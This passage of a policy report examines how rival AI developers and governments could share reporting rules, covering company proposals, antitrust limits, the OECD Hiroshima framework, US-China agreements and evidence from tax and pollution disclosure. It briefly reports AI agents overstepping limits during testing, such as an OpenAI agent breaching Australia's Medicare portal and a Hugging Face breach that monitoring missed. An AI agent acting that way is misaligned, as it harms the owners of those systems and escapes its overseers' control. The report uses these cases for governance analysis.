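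These proposals support the claim that companies are more willing to take precautions when their rivals must take them too. All the proposals go beyond reporting, which suggests that the three executives do not expect disclosure alone to remove competitive pressure. American leadership could be a weakness, however. Allies might accept a US-led body if they had a say in its standards, but China is much less likely to accept one, and American developers regularly cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

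OpenAI went further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what counts as passing. OpenAI also decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, as a possible common measure of progress. In the formal race models, publishing capabilities can make rivals more or less careful, so publishing this measure would be safer with a binding limit than without one.

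A common objection is that established companies gain from rules they help to write. They can choose duties they already meet, and a testing regime that costs them little could keep a smaller company out of the market. They also have the staff to attend every consultation and lend experts to the regulator. Lehane replies that the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not entrench incumbents. A high threshold would spare most start-ups, but it would still cover the competitor that incumbents have most reason to fear, a new company about to catch up with them.

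One way to judge a company's sincerity is to see whether it supports rules that would have constrained it. Lehane's statement of 9 September supports one such rule, which would require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models circumvent during testing. By then, OpenAI had known of the Medicare breach for about four weeks without telling the Australian government. The proposed rule would have bound OpenAI where its voluntary conduct fell short. Incumbents can support a useful rule for selfish reasons, so legislators should judge the rule by its effects and have people without a stake in the industry set the thresholds.

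### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

If each company is willing to be more careful as long as the others are, they could in principle sign a contract that commits them all to it, but competition law makes this risky. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and the authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel.

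A safety motive is not a reliable defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring enough benefit to consumers, but the companies must prove that benefit.

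A case from the car industry is even closer to the AI problem. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though their cars had the technology to do so. AI companies may all follow a legal minimum, but a private agreement never to exceed it could be illegal, and it would also keep them from making their systems safer than the law requires.

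Companies can usually share a testing method or warn each other about a security flaw without limiting what anyone sells. An agreement about how capable models may become is riskier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want such an agreement from other developers. Conditional pledges such as Anthropic's avoid a formal agreement because the company decides alone, but competitors have no right to enforce them.

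Public rules largely avoid the antitrust problem. A developer that delays a release because a statute requires it is obeying the law, and US law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a statute. A state can also shield private cooperation if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what the companies do. Informal approval from federal officials gives much less protection, which could matter for arrangements such as the White House accord. Legislators who want companies to slow down together need to write the duty into law or explicitly authorise the agreement. Even then, a national law will not bind a foreign developer that stays out of that country's market.

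## International AI agreements and declarations as precedents

Since 2023, governments and companies have agreed on several international documents about AI, some of which involve reporting. Their value as models for harmonised rules depends on who takes part, what they report, to whom, in what format, who checks the reports, and what happens to participants that do not report.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What they report | To whom | Format | Who checks | If a participant is silent |
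|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G7 Hiroshima reporting framework** (2025) | Organisations in eligible countries | How they manage AI risks | OECD, which publishes the reports | Common questionnaire | OECD, for completeness only | Possible removal from a web page |
| **OECD incident framework** (2025) | Any body that adopts it | AI incidents | The adopting body | 29 common criteria | The adopting body | Nothing |
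| **Bletchley Declaration** (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing specific | Nobody specific | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Seoul commitments** (2024) | 20 companies | Safety frameworks | The public, with some details for governments | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Council of Europe convention** (2024) | Governments that ratify it | How they apply the treaty | The other parties | The parties decide | The parties, and national oversight bodies | Diplomatic pressure |
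| **Delhi company commitments** (2026) | Leading developers | Aggregate data on AI use | The public and policymakers | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Network of testing institutes** (2024) | Nine countries and the EU | Test methods and joint results | One another, and partly the public | Varies by exercise | The institutes test models themselves | Nothing |
| **UN scientific panel** (2025) | 40 experts | A yearly review of evidence | UN members | The panel decides | The panel | Nothing |
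| **US–China incident channel** (2026) | Two governments | "AI incidents" | Each other | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The convention is the only binding treaty in the table, and it requires governments to report. The Hiroshima framework comes closest to harmonised reporting by companies.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) under Japan's presidency in May 2023. That October its leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from an advocacy group, summarises the code's eleven actions, which are to:

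1. identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life
2. look for weaknesses and misuse after release
3. publish what systems can and cannot do
4. share information, including about incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
6. invest in security
7. help people recognise AI-generated content
8. research safety
9. apply AI to global problems such as disease and climate change
10. support technical standards
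11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

At first nobody could tell who was following the G7's AI code of conduct. In March 2024 G7 ministers called for a way to monitor compliance, and the OECD developed a questionnaire. Twenty organisations from ten countries tried a draft between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version in February 2025, with 39 mostly open-ended questions in seven sections.

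Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that promised at the launch to take part. Twelve of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had reported by late April. Amazon followed in October.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, reports receive light checks. Officials confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. An organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, or acts against what it reported, may lose its place on a web page of participants. The OECD stresses that this listing is not an endorsement, so losing it would do a company little harm.

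### How many reports there are

Published counts of the Hiroshima reports differ because organisations can report at any time. The OECD's dated list explains the differences.

| Date | Reports | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | First round complete |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital added |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA added |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys added |
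| 2 October 2026 | 31 in the new round | First reports under the revised questionnaire |
| 19 November 2026 | 35 in the new round | Four small organisations added |

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports under the Hiroshima framework. In September 2025, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* later gave the number analysed in that paper as 25, but only 20 reports existed when the paper came out, so 25 must be the total for the year.

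Meta and xAI signed the Seoul commitments but have not reported in either round. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to use the new questionnaire, but fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list by late November. Mistral and Amazon were among those without one. More may follow, since the OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

No Chinese company appears on the list either. Participants must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so the framework cannot cover Chinese developers even if they are willing to take part.

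### What readers could learn from the first reports

The fullest outside review is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. It draws on the 24 reports available by November 2025, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews. It concludes that the flexible format attracted a wide range of participants but made their reports hard to compare.

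Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers and others as businesses using AI. The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, and an appendix by Bogen and colleagues shows that length had little to do with an organisation's importance. Anthropic's report had 10 pages, while the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had 14.

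The questions were part of the problem, because many asked only whether an organisation did something. Companies could say that they had a privacy policy or tested their models for weaknesses, and give no results. Most did not clearly distinguish their current practices from their plans. About a third relied heavily on links to other web pages, which a company can later change or delete. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and pointed readers to documents they had already published.

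A company would therefore struggle to confirm from these reports that a competitor was being careful. For example, Anthropic's conditional pledge to match its competitors' safeguards requires strong evidence about those safeguards. A link to a competitor's published safety policy gives Anthropic no new information.

The reports seem to have been more useful to the companies writing them. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that participants valued the exercise for internal coordination and clarifying who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues also see a benefit for business customers choosing between suppliers. But these findings rest mainly on what participants and other interested people said, and include no measurement of whether any company became safer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the review's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business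 by the time it came out.

Companies may also resist a better format. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to scoring or ranking the reports, according to a summary by Bogen and colleagues. A company with weak practices has a reason to prefer reports that nobody can compare. If participation is voluntary, the organisers have to keep such companies involved, so a common format may reveal only as much as the most reluctant participants will accept.

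### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), it sorts questions by an organisation's role, so a company that only uses AI does not have to explain how it trains models. It also covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which OECD's *Inside AI risk management* presents as a way to make practices easier to compare.

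The new format lets readers count practices. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the first 31 organisations build or use agents. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed an agent together with the tools, data and outside systems it could reach. This finding is useful because agents had broken into outside systems during tests in the preceding year.

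Counting a company's practices does not show how well they work. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it had monitoring in place, although that monitoring did not cover the breach. A reader would need to know what share of agent activity the company monitored and how often that monitoring missed problems.

The revision has also moved the framework away from frontier developers. Nine of the 31 organisations are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, whereas none of the 2025 reports came from France. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so a government's encouragement apparently increases participation. A report from a transport operator may help its suppliers and passengers, but it does not reduce competitive pressure between OpenAI and xAI.

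Companies that already comply with EU law can reuse some of their work. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compare the new questions with the AI Act and its code of practice. They report that EU requirements cover the subject of 80 percent of the questions, and that 58 percent of those match strongly or partly, which is about 46 percent of all the questions. The saving is modest and does not amount to mutual recognition, because the OECD states that a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other set of rules.

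Salesforce's head of ethics nevertheless calls fragmented regulation the main obstacle to responsible AI adoption and recommends the framework as a remedy (OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*). Salesforce sells AI to businesses in many countries and would gain from simpler rules, but for now a Hiroshima report adds to its reporting work.

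By March 2026, the process's group of friendly governments had grown to 66 countries and regions. CAIDP supports the process but argues that voluntary commitments cannot give people the legal protection they need. The reporting record also suggests that such commitments have limits. Most leading Western developers will fill in a common questionnaire while some of their rivals do not, but the questionnaire covers little that they would mind revealing.

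### A shared definition of an AI incident

The OECD has separately tried to establish common terms for harm caused by AI. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A "serious" incident causes a more severe form of these harms, such as a death.

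An AI "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This category matters because many of the agent cases of 2026 caused no clear injury or damage. The Gemini case, for example, was at least a hazard. The OECD's list of harms is close to the EU's definition of a serious incident, but neither the EU nor the US states generally require developers to report hazards.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, most of them optional. They cover what happened, when and where, whom it harmed and how badly, which industry it occurred in, and what is known about the AI system. A country can keep its own law and still record incidents in a form that other countries can read. As with the Financial Stability Board's common format for banks, no company has to report under the framework until a government adopts the criteria and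 makes reporting mandatory.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which relies on news coverage. It can show which kinds of problem journalists are finding, but not incidents that companies keep to themselves. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal happened in June 2026 but became news only in September, so the monitor could not have alerted anyone to it before then.

### What other agreements add

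At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not specify what document developers should produce, who should receive it or when. The summit also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, which became the yearly *International AI Safety Report*, so governments with very different laws could at least draw on the same summary of the evidence.

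AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. If details were too sensitive to publish, the companies agreed to share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The signatories included the main American developers and Zhipu AI, a Chinese one, which shows that companies from rival countries can accept the same disclosure promise. But each company chose its own thresholds and format, so readers cannot tell which company is taking more risk by comparing their frameworks.

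The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Each government that joins must report within two years, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and private companies. The parties decide on a common format for these reports. Unlike the other instruments in the table, the convention would require governments to explain their AI laws to one another, so each could compare the others' laws with its own.

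The convention is less useful for frontier AI. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, although it still covers testing that could interfere with human rights. Most of the 2026 agent incidents occurred during developers' work before release. China took no part in negotiating the convention.

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, leading developers promised to share anonymised, aggregate data on how people use AI, partly to help governments understand its effects on jobs. The data could fill a gap in what companies disclose, but would not cover dangerous capabilities. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes a discussion at the summit, hosted by Japan, Infosys, Microsoft and the OECD, about common reporting and trust across borders. The discussion produced no new reporting duty.

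The network of government testing institutes, launched in November 2024, works to make test results comparable, which a common reporting form cannot do. If the British and Japanese institutes test the same model in different ways, their results may differ even when both are honest. Members have run joint exercises to find out why results vary and to agree on better methods. Without such agreement, a government has little basis for accepting another's test results. The network includes the United States but not China.

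The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a global dialogue where governments can discuss it. Companies do not have to give the panel any information. The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over US objections, which suggests that even a body with no power over companies can be unacceptable to one of the two leading AI powers.

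### What the United States and China have put in writing

The United States and China came close to a reporting arrangement in 2026, but very little of it is in writing. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

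The United States and China went further at a summit in Washington in September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Each government then published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

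The White House text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version refers to AI throughout. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new name. The difference in wording may be only branding, but a future rule about "super intelligence incidents" could be much narrower than one about AI incidents. In the sentences that announce the channel, neither government defines an incident, sets a deadline or names the office that would receive a message.

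ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Officials use a crisis line when they already fear an event could cause a conflict, whereas routine reports would also cover smaller failures and could reveal a pattern before a crisis.

The channel is also limited on the American side because the US government can share only what it knows. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's database during a test, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, no federal law would require the company to tell the US government, and state laws would probably not apply. Beijing might discover the intrusion itself and use the channel to ask for an explanation that American officials could not give. A domestic reporting requirement would make the channel much more useful, and the United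 States could adopt one without China's agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his remarks more fully. In them, Bessent limited the ban on autonomous action to "major military actions" and distinguished the understanding from the two countries' competition over AI.

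Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The agreement includes no known duty to report, and an outsider could hardly check whether a human had taken part in a military decision. It is a weaker precedent for reporting than September's channel, which at least appears in two official texts.

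### China's own proposals

China has presented its own plans for global AI governance since 2023. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for systems to test and evaluate AI risks, and for countries to share information about safety threats and prepare joint responses. At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. These proposals do not specify which companies would report, what they would disclose, or who would check it.

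International AI agreements and declarations also serve a diplomatic purpose. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China gains influence by presenting itself as the more responsible power, whether or not it would open its own developers to inspection.

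The United States has rejected global governance of AI through international bodies, and China is outside the OECD's framework, so each has a forum that the other avoids or cannot join. Both countries could in principle still use a common incident form. A government can adopt the OECD's criteria without joining the OECD, and China has a reason to consider similar criteria because it has called for information-sharing.

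### Does an arms race lead to deregulation?

A more basic objection is that governments in a race will not accept any rule that might slow them down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this outlook the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments and companies argue that a country must give up safety oversight to keep a rival from dominating AI. If every country does so, all become less secure.

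Abiri rejects the three assumptions he considers necessary to justify sacrificing safeguards for speed: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that being ahead brings more security than a country loses by going without safeguards. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads do not last. Well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. And countries that race without safeguards spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to their enemies.

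Short leads are less reassuring than they sound. A lead that disappears within months is a smaller prize, but it also means competitors are close together, and in formal race models close competitors have the strongest reason to cut corners. A few months could also be decisive if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and a small gap on a chatbot test does not rule that out.

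Abiri's point about cost is strongest for reporting rules, because the paperwork costs a frontier developer little compared with a delayed release. Fear of falling behind competitors is therefore a poor reason to oppose a reporting requirement, though it might be a reason to oppose a compulsory delay.

If Abiri is right about all three assumptions, a country would be better off regulating even if its rival did not. Governments would then be making a mistake rather than facing a prisoner's dilemma, and they would need better evidence more than harmonisation. Shared rules become essential only if restraint puts a country at a disadvantage.

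The evidence is mixed on whether viewing AI as a race leads governments to deregulate. As evidence that it does, Abiri cites Trump's orders against AI safeguards, Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and a proposal, whose supporters invoked China, to ban state AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google used similar language when they asked the US government for favourable policies.

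But the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and three states have since adopted reporting laws. China reviews public chatbots before they launch, even though it is also competing in AI. In June 2026, the Trump administration itself slowed an American company, Anthropic, by placing export controls on its models for national security reasons.

Governments in a race seem to resist duties that they think will slow their own companies for the public's benefit, but are readier to impose controls that keep a technology from foreigners or give officials advance knowledge of it. The race outlook is also hard to separate from ordinary lobbying, since companies that dislike regulation have an interest in saying that it helps China. Abiri attributes the outlook's persistence partly to the interests it serves.

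### Is shared reporting modest enough for rivals?

One reply to the deregulation argument is that reporting requires so little that even rivals could agree to it, since neither country would have to stop training a model or limit its capabilities. The incident channel gives this reply some support, because the United States and China accepted the channel in the same year that they failed to reach a formal agreement on AI.

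No instrument yet gives the United States and China comparable reports about each other's frontier developers. The agreements that both countries have joined, such as the Bletchley Declaration, require no particular report. The Hiroshima framework has detailed questions but excludes Chinese companies. The Seoul commitments brought in developers from both countries by letting each developer write its own rules.

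Even when reporting is inexpensive, a rival's main reasons to refuse remain. A detailed incident report can reveal a security flaw before the company has fixed it, and a report on dangerous capabilities can show how far ahead a developer is. A government may also suspect that its own companies will report honestly while its rival's will not. Democracies with a free press are more exposed to this problem because journalists and employees can reveal what a company has left out.

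A first agreement could avoid much of this by covering only incidents that have already affected the other country. A notice might give the date, the system affected, whether the intrusion is continuing and whom to contact. Neither government would need to disclose the model's design or its test results, and the victim could check much of the notice against its own records. Such a rule would have covered a Chinese equivalent of the Medicare breach.

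Prompt notice of AI accidents would do little to relieve competitive pressure. A government that receives it still does not know how carefully its rival tests new models, or whether the rival would match a slowdown. Answering those questions requires reports about precautions and some means of verification, and a country that fears losing the race has more reason to refuse both.

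## Measured effects of shared reporting rules in tax, accounting, pollution and banking

Shared reporting rules in tax, accounting, pollution and banking are old enough for economists to have measured their effects. Most studies compare how firms or countries covered by a rule changed with how uncovered ones changed over the same period. The difference is a good estimate of the rule's effect if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. The difference overstates the effect if people respond to the rule by moving money or pollution from the covered group to the uncovered one.

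### The tax treaties of 2009

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, though almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens. The treaties were also weak, because a foreign tax authority had to name a suspect before it could get any information. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

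Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, examined how depositors reacted to treaties. They used quarterly data on deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositor's country, and compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. If tax evaders own roughly half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 percent.

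However, the total held in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven that still had no treaty with it. The havens that cooperated least gained customers from those that cooperated most. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

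This relocation is also the main weakness of the 11 percent estimate. When a depositor moves $1 million from Switzerland to a haven without a treaty, deposits fall in one group and rise in the other, so the gap between the groups grows by $2 million although no money has returned to the depositor's home country. The data also record only the immediate owner of an account. If a French resident owns a Swiss account through a Panamanian company, the data assign the deposit to Panama. Johannesen and Zucman found that the treaties had no effect on deposits between banks, which makes it less likely that an unrelated financial trend explains their results.

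### A coverage gap in the Common Reporting Standard

Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, tax authorities exchange information about accounts held by foreign residents automatically instead of on request. Banks and other financial institutions identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to the local tax authority, which sends the information once a year to the country where each customer lives. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

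The United States, the world's largest financial centre, did not join the standard. Its own law makes foreign banks report on American customers, but it gives other countries less information in return. When Switzerland joined, a European with a hidden account there could declare it, bring the money home, or move it to an American bank, which would not automatically report it under the standard.

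Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, looked for such transfers in data on deposits held by residents of EU and OECD countries from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. They compared six havens that joined the standard with non-haven countries, and then the United States with the other non-havens.

| Where the deposits were | Average total | Estimated change | In dollars |
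|---|---|---|---|
| Six havens inside the standard | $389 billion | Down 11.9% | Down $46 billion |
| United States, outside the standard | $551 billion | Up 10.9% | Up $60 billion |

Deposits in the havens fell much more, by 27.9 percent, among depositors from outside the EU. An earlier European scheme had already covered many EU residents, so the new standard changed less for them. The journal version, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), reports an overall fall of 11.5 percent.

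Taken at face value, the American increase was large enough to absorb all the money that left the six havens. The evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence for the fall in the havens. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). It also comes from one country, so any other event that attracted foreign money to the United States at the time could have produced the same result. The data do not follow individual deposits. Casi and colleagues found no comparable increase in Britain, Luxembourg, Hong Kong, Guernsey or Switzerland, which all joined the standard. This is what one would expect if depositors were looking for a country outside it.

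A gap like this can become more valuable as more countries join. A secrecy haven attracts few customers when it competes with dozens of others, but the last large one can attract customers from all of them. The outsider then has less reason to join, just as the unbound team in the two-team race calculation did slightly better by staying outside the safety floor. The United States has moved further from transparency. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, the US Treasury announced a final rule that exempts American companies from reporting who ultimately owns them.

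Even with this gap, the Common Reporting Standard seems to have reduced tax evasion considerably. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, estimate that automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax that residents owed on foreign wealth but did not pay. Most of the response came from people bringing money home. Studies of deposits can miss part of the benefit, because the figures don't change when someone keeps a Swiss account but starts paying tax on it.

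Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority, which limits how far the Danish result applies elsewhere. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, a summary for Oxford University's Centre for Business Taxation, warns that developing countries may benefit less because they have less capacity to process the reports.

### Gaps inside participating countries

Parrinello cites preliminary research suggesting that the wealth reported from tax havens is about 40 percent below the actual amount. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the standard may cover up to 70 percent of households' offshore financial wealth, depending on how much of it countries count twice. Both estimates imply that a substantial share goes unreported even though most havens have joined.

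Some of the money escapes reporting because the standard covers bank accounts and securities but not property. About 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate. Governments have since agreed to exchange information on property and crypto-assets, but the first exchanges are not due until 2028, and fewer countries have signed up.

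Account holders can also influence how a bank classifies them. A company must disclose its true owners if it mainly holds investments, but not if it runs an active business. The company declares which kind it is when it opens the account. The bank is supposed to check, but may not do so carefully if it wants to keep the customer. AI laws also rely initially on the developer's own judgement, for example about whether an incident meets the legal definition.

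Researchers who studied leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man found that the bank itself did not have to report 81 percent of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. That duty had passed to investment funds, trust companies and other small firms, some of which the customers themselves controlled, so third-party reporting had become self-reporting. Parrinello recommends returning the duty to banks, which have more to lose from a scandal.

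Wealthy people can buy citizenship from some governments for as little as $100,000, and the new passport can lead a bank to send its report on them to the wrong tax authority. After countries introduced such schemes, deposits in tax havens that appeared to belong to their residents rose by about 50 percent.

### Common standards and uneven enforcement

The Common Reporting Standard has one text, but each country writes it into its own law and supervises its own banks. Spengel, Casi and colleagues (2019), in *A Call to Action*, compared 41 national versions and recommended making them more alike. Later research suggests governments also need to look at how each country enforces its version.

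*Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) used daily records of bank transfers to Norway from 41 tax havens. It compared accounts in one haven owned by a company in another, such as a Swiss account owned by a Cayman Islands company, with accounts whose direct owner was in the same haven as the bank. The first arrangement was a common way to hide wealth, and the new standard exposed it by requiring banks to identify the person behind the company.

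After data collection began, transfers to Norway from the exposed accounts rose by up to 73 percent where the haven enforced the standard strongly, but the researchers found no response where enforcement was weak. In a separate analysis of deposits worldwide, deposits in havens fell by an average of 26 percent. The fall was nearly twice as large for countries with highly digitised tax authorities as for those that relied on paper. Reports therefore had more effect when the sending country checked them and the receiving country could use them.

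The main weakness is that countries choose how strictly to enforce the rules, and rich countries can afford to do more. Alstadsæter and colleagues obtained similar results after excluding the richest economies, but strict havens may still differ from lax ones in other ways. The 73 percent figure also covers only transfers to one country with a strong tax authority.

Accounting researchers also had to separate the effects of a common standard from the effects of its enforcement. From 2005 the EU required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in their group accounts, and many other countries adopted them around the same time. Supporters expected comparable accounts to make investors more willing to trade. Economists test this by measuring liquidity, or how cheaply investors can buy and sell a share. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail,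 Leuz and Verdi, 2008) compared companies in 26 adopting countries with companies elsewhere and found that liquidity improved by about 3 to 6 percent.

In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) separated the effect of the new accounting standards from that of stricter supervision of company accounts, which several governments had introduced at the same time. They used share-trading data to compare adopting countries that had strengthened supervision with those that had not. Shares had become easier to trade almost entirely in five European countries that had strengthened enforcement: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Other adopting countries gained little, even if their legal systems were already strong. Companies that faced stricter enforcement without switching standards at the same time saw a similar improvement.

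Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that something else about those five countries could explain part of the result, because governments did not strengthen enforcement at random. Common standards may still be useful, since comparable reports seem to help investors who have reason to believe them. DeFond, Hu and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Mandatory IFRS Adoption on Foreign Mutual Fund Ownership*, found that foreign funds invested more in companies when many of those companies' competitors began using the same standards, provided that the country implemented them credibly.

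Harmonisation can widen the differences between countries. In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2016), Christensen, Hail and Leuz studied EU directives on transparency and market abuse. Member states adopted the directives at different times, largely because of their legislative procedures, which gave the researchers a better comparison than the switch to IFRS. Liquidity improved more in countries that implemented the rules strictly and already had strict regulation. If several countries copied the EU's AI code word for word, those with experienced regulators could benefit most, and companies in the others might change very little.

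### Publishing pollution figures

The tax and accounting studies mostly concern financial reporting, but disclosure can also affect physical harm. From 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required facilities emitting more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency published the figures in a form that was easy to search and compare. The programme set no limit on emissions, so it is a useful test of what reporting can do without a minimum safety standard.

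Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared power plants that had to report their emissions with smaller plants that did not. They tracked both groups using other federal data. Reporting plants reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent relative to the others, and the effect was stronger for plants owned by publicly traded companies. Investors and the public may therefore have pressured companies to cut emissions that they had no legal duty to cut.

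Companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted emissions towards the non-reporting ones. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore relocation, which inflates the estimate, as it did with bank deposits. Large power plants also differ from small ones, and natural gas became much cheaper in the same years, which further weakens the comparison. The researchers try to account for such differences, but they could not assign the reporting duty at random.

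An AI developer could respond similarly by keeping a model just below a computation threshold, or by using a risky system internally, where the public report would not describe it. A rule that covers the whole company is harder to avoid in these ways than one that covers individual models.

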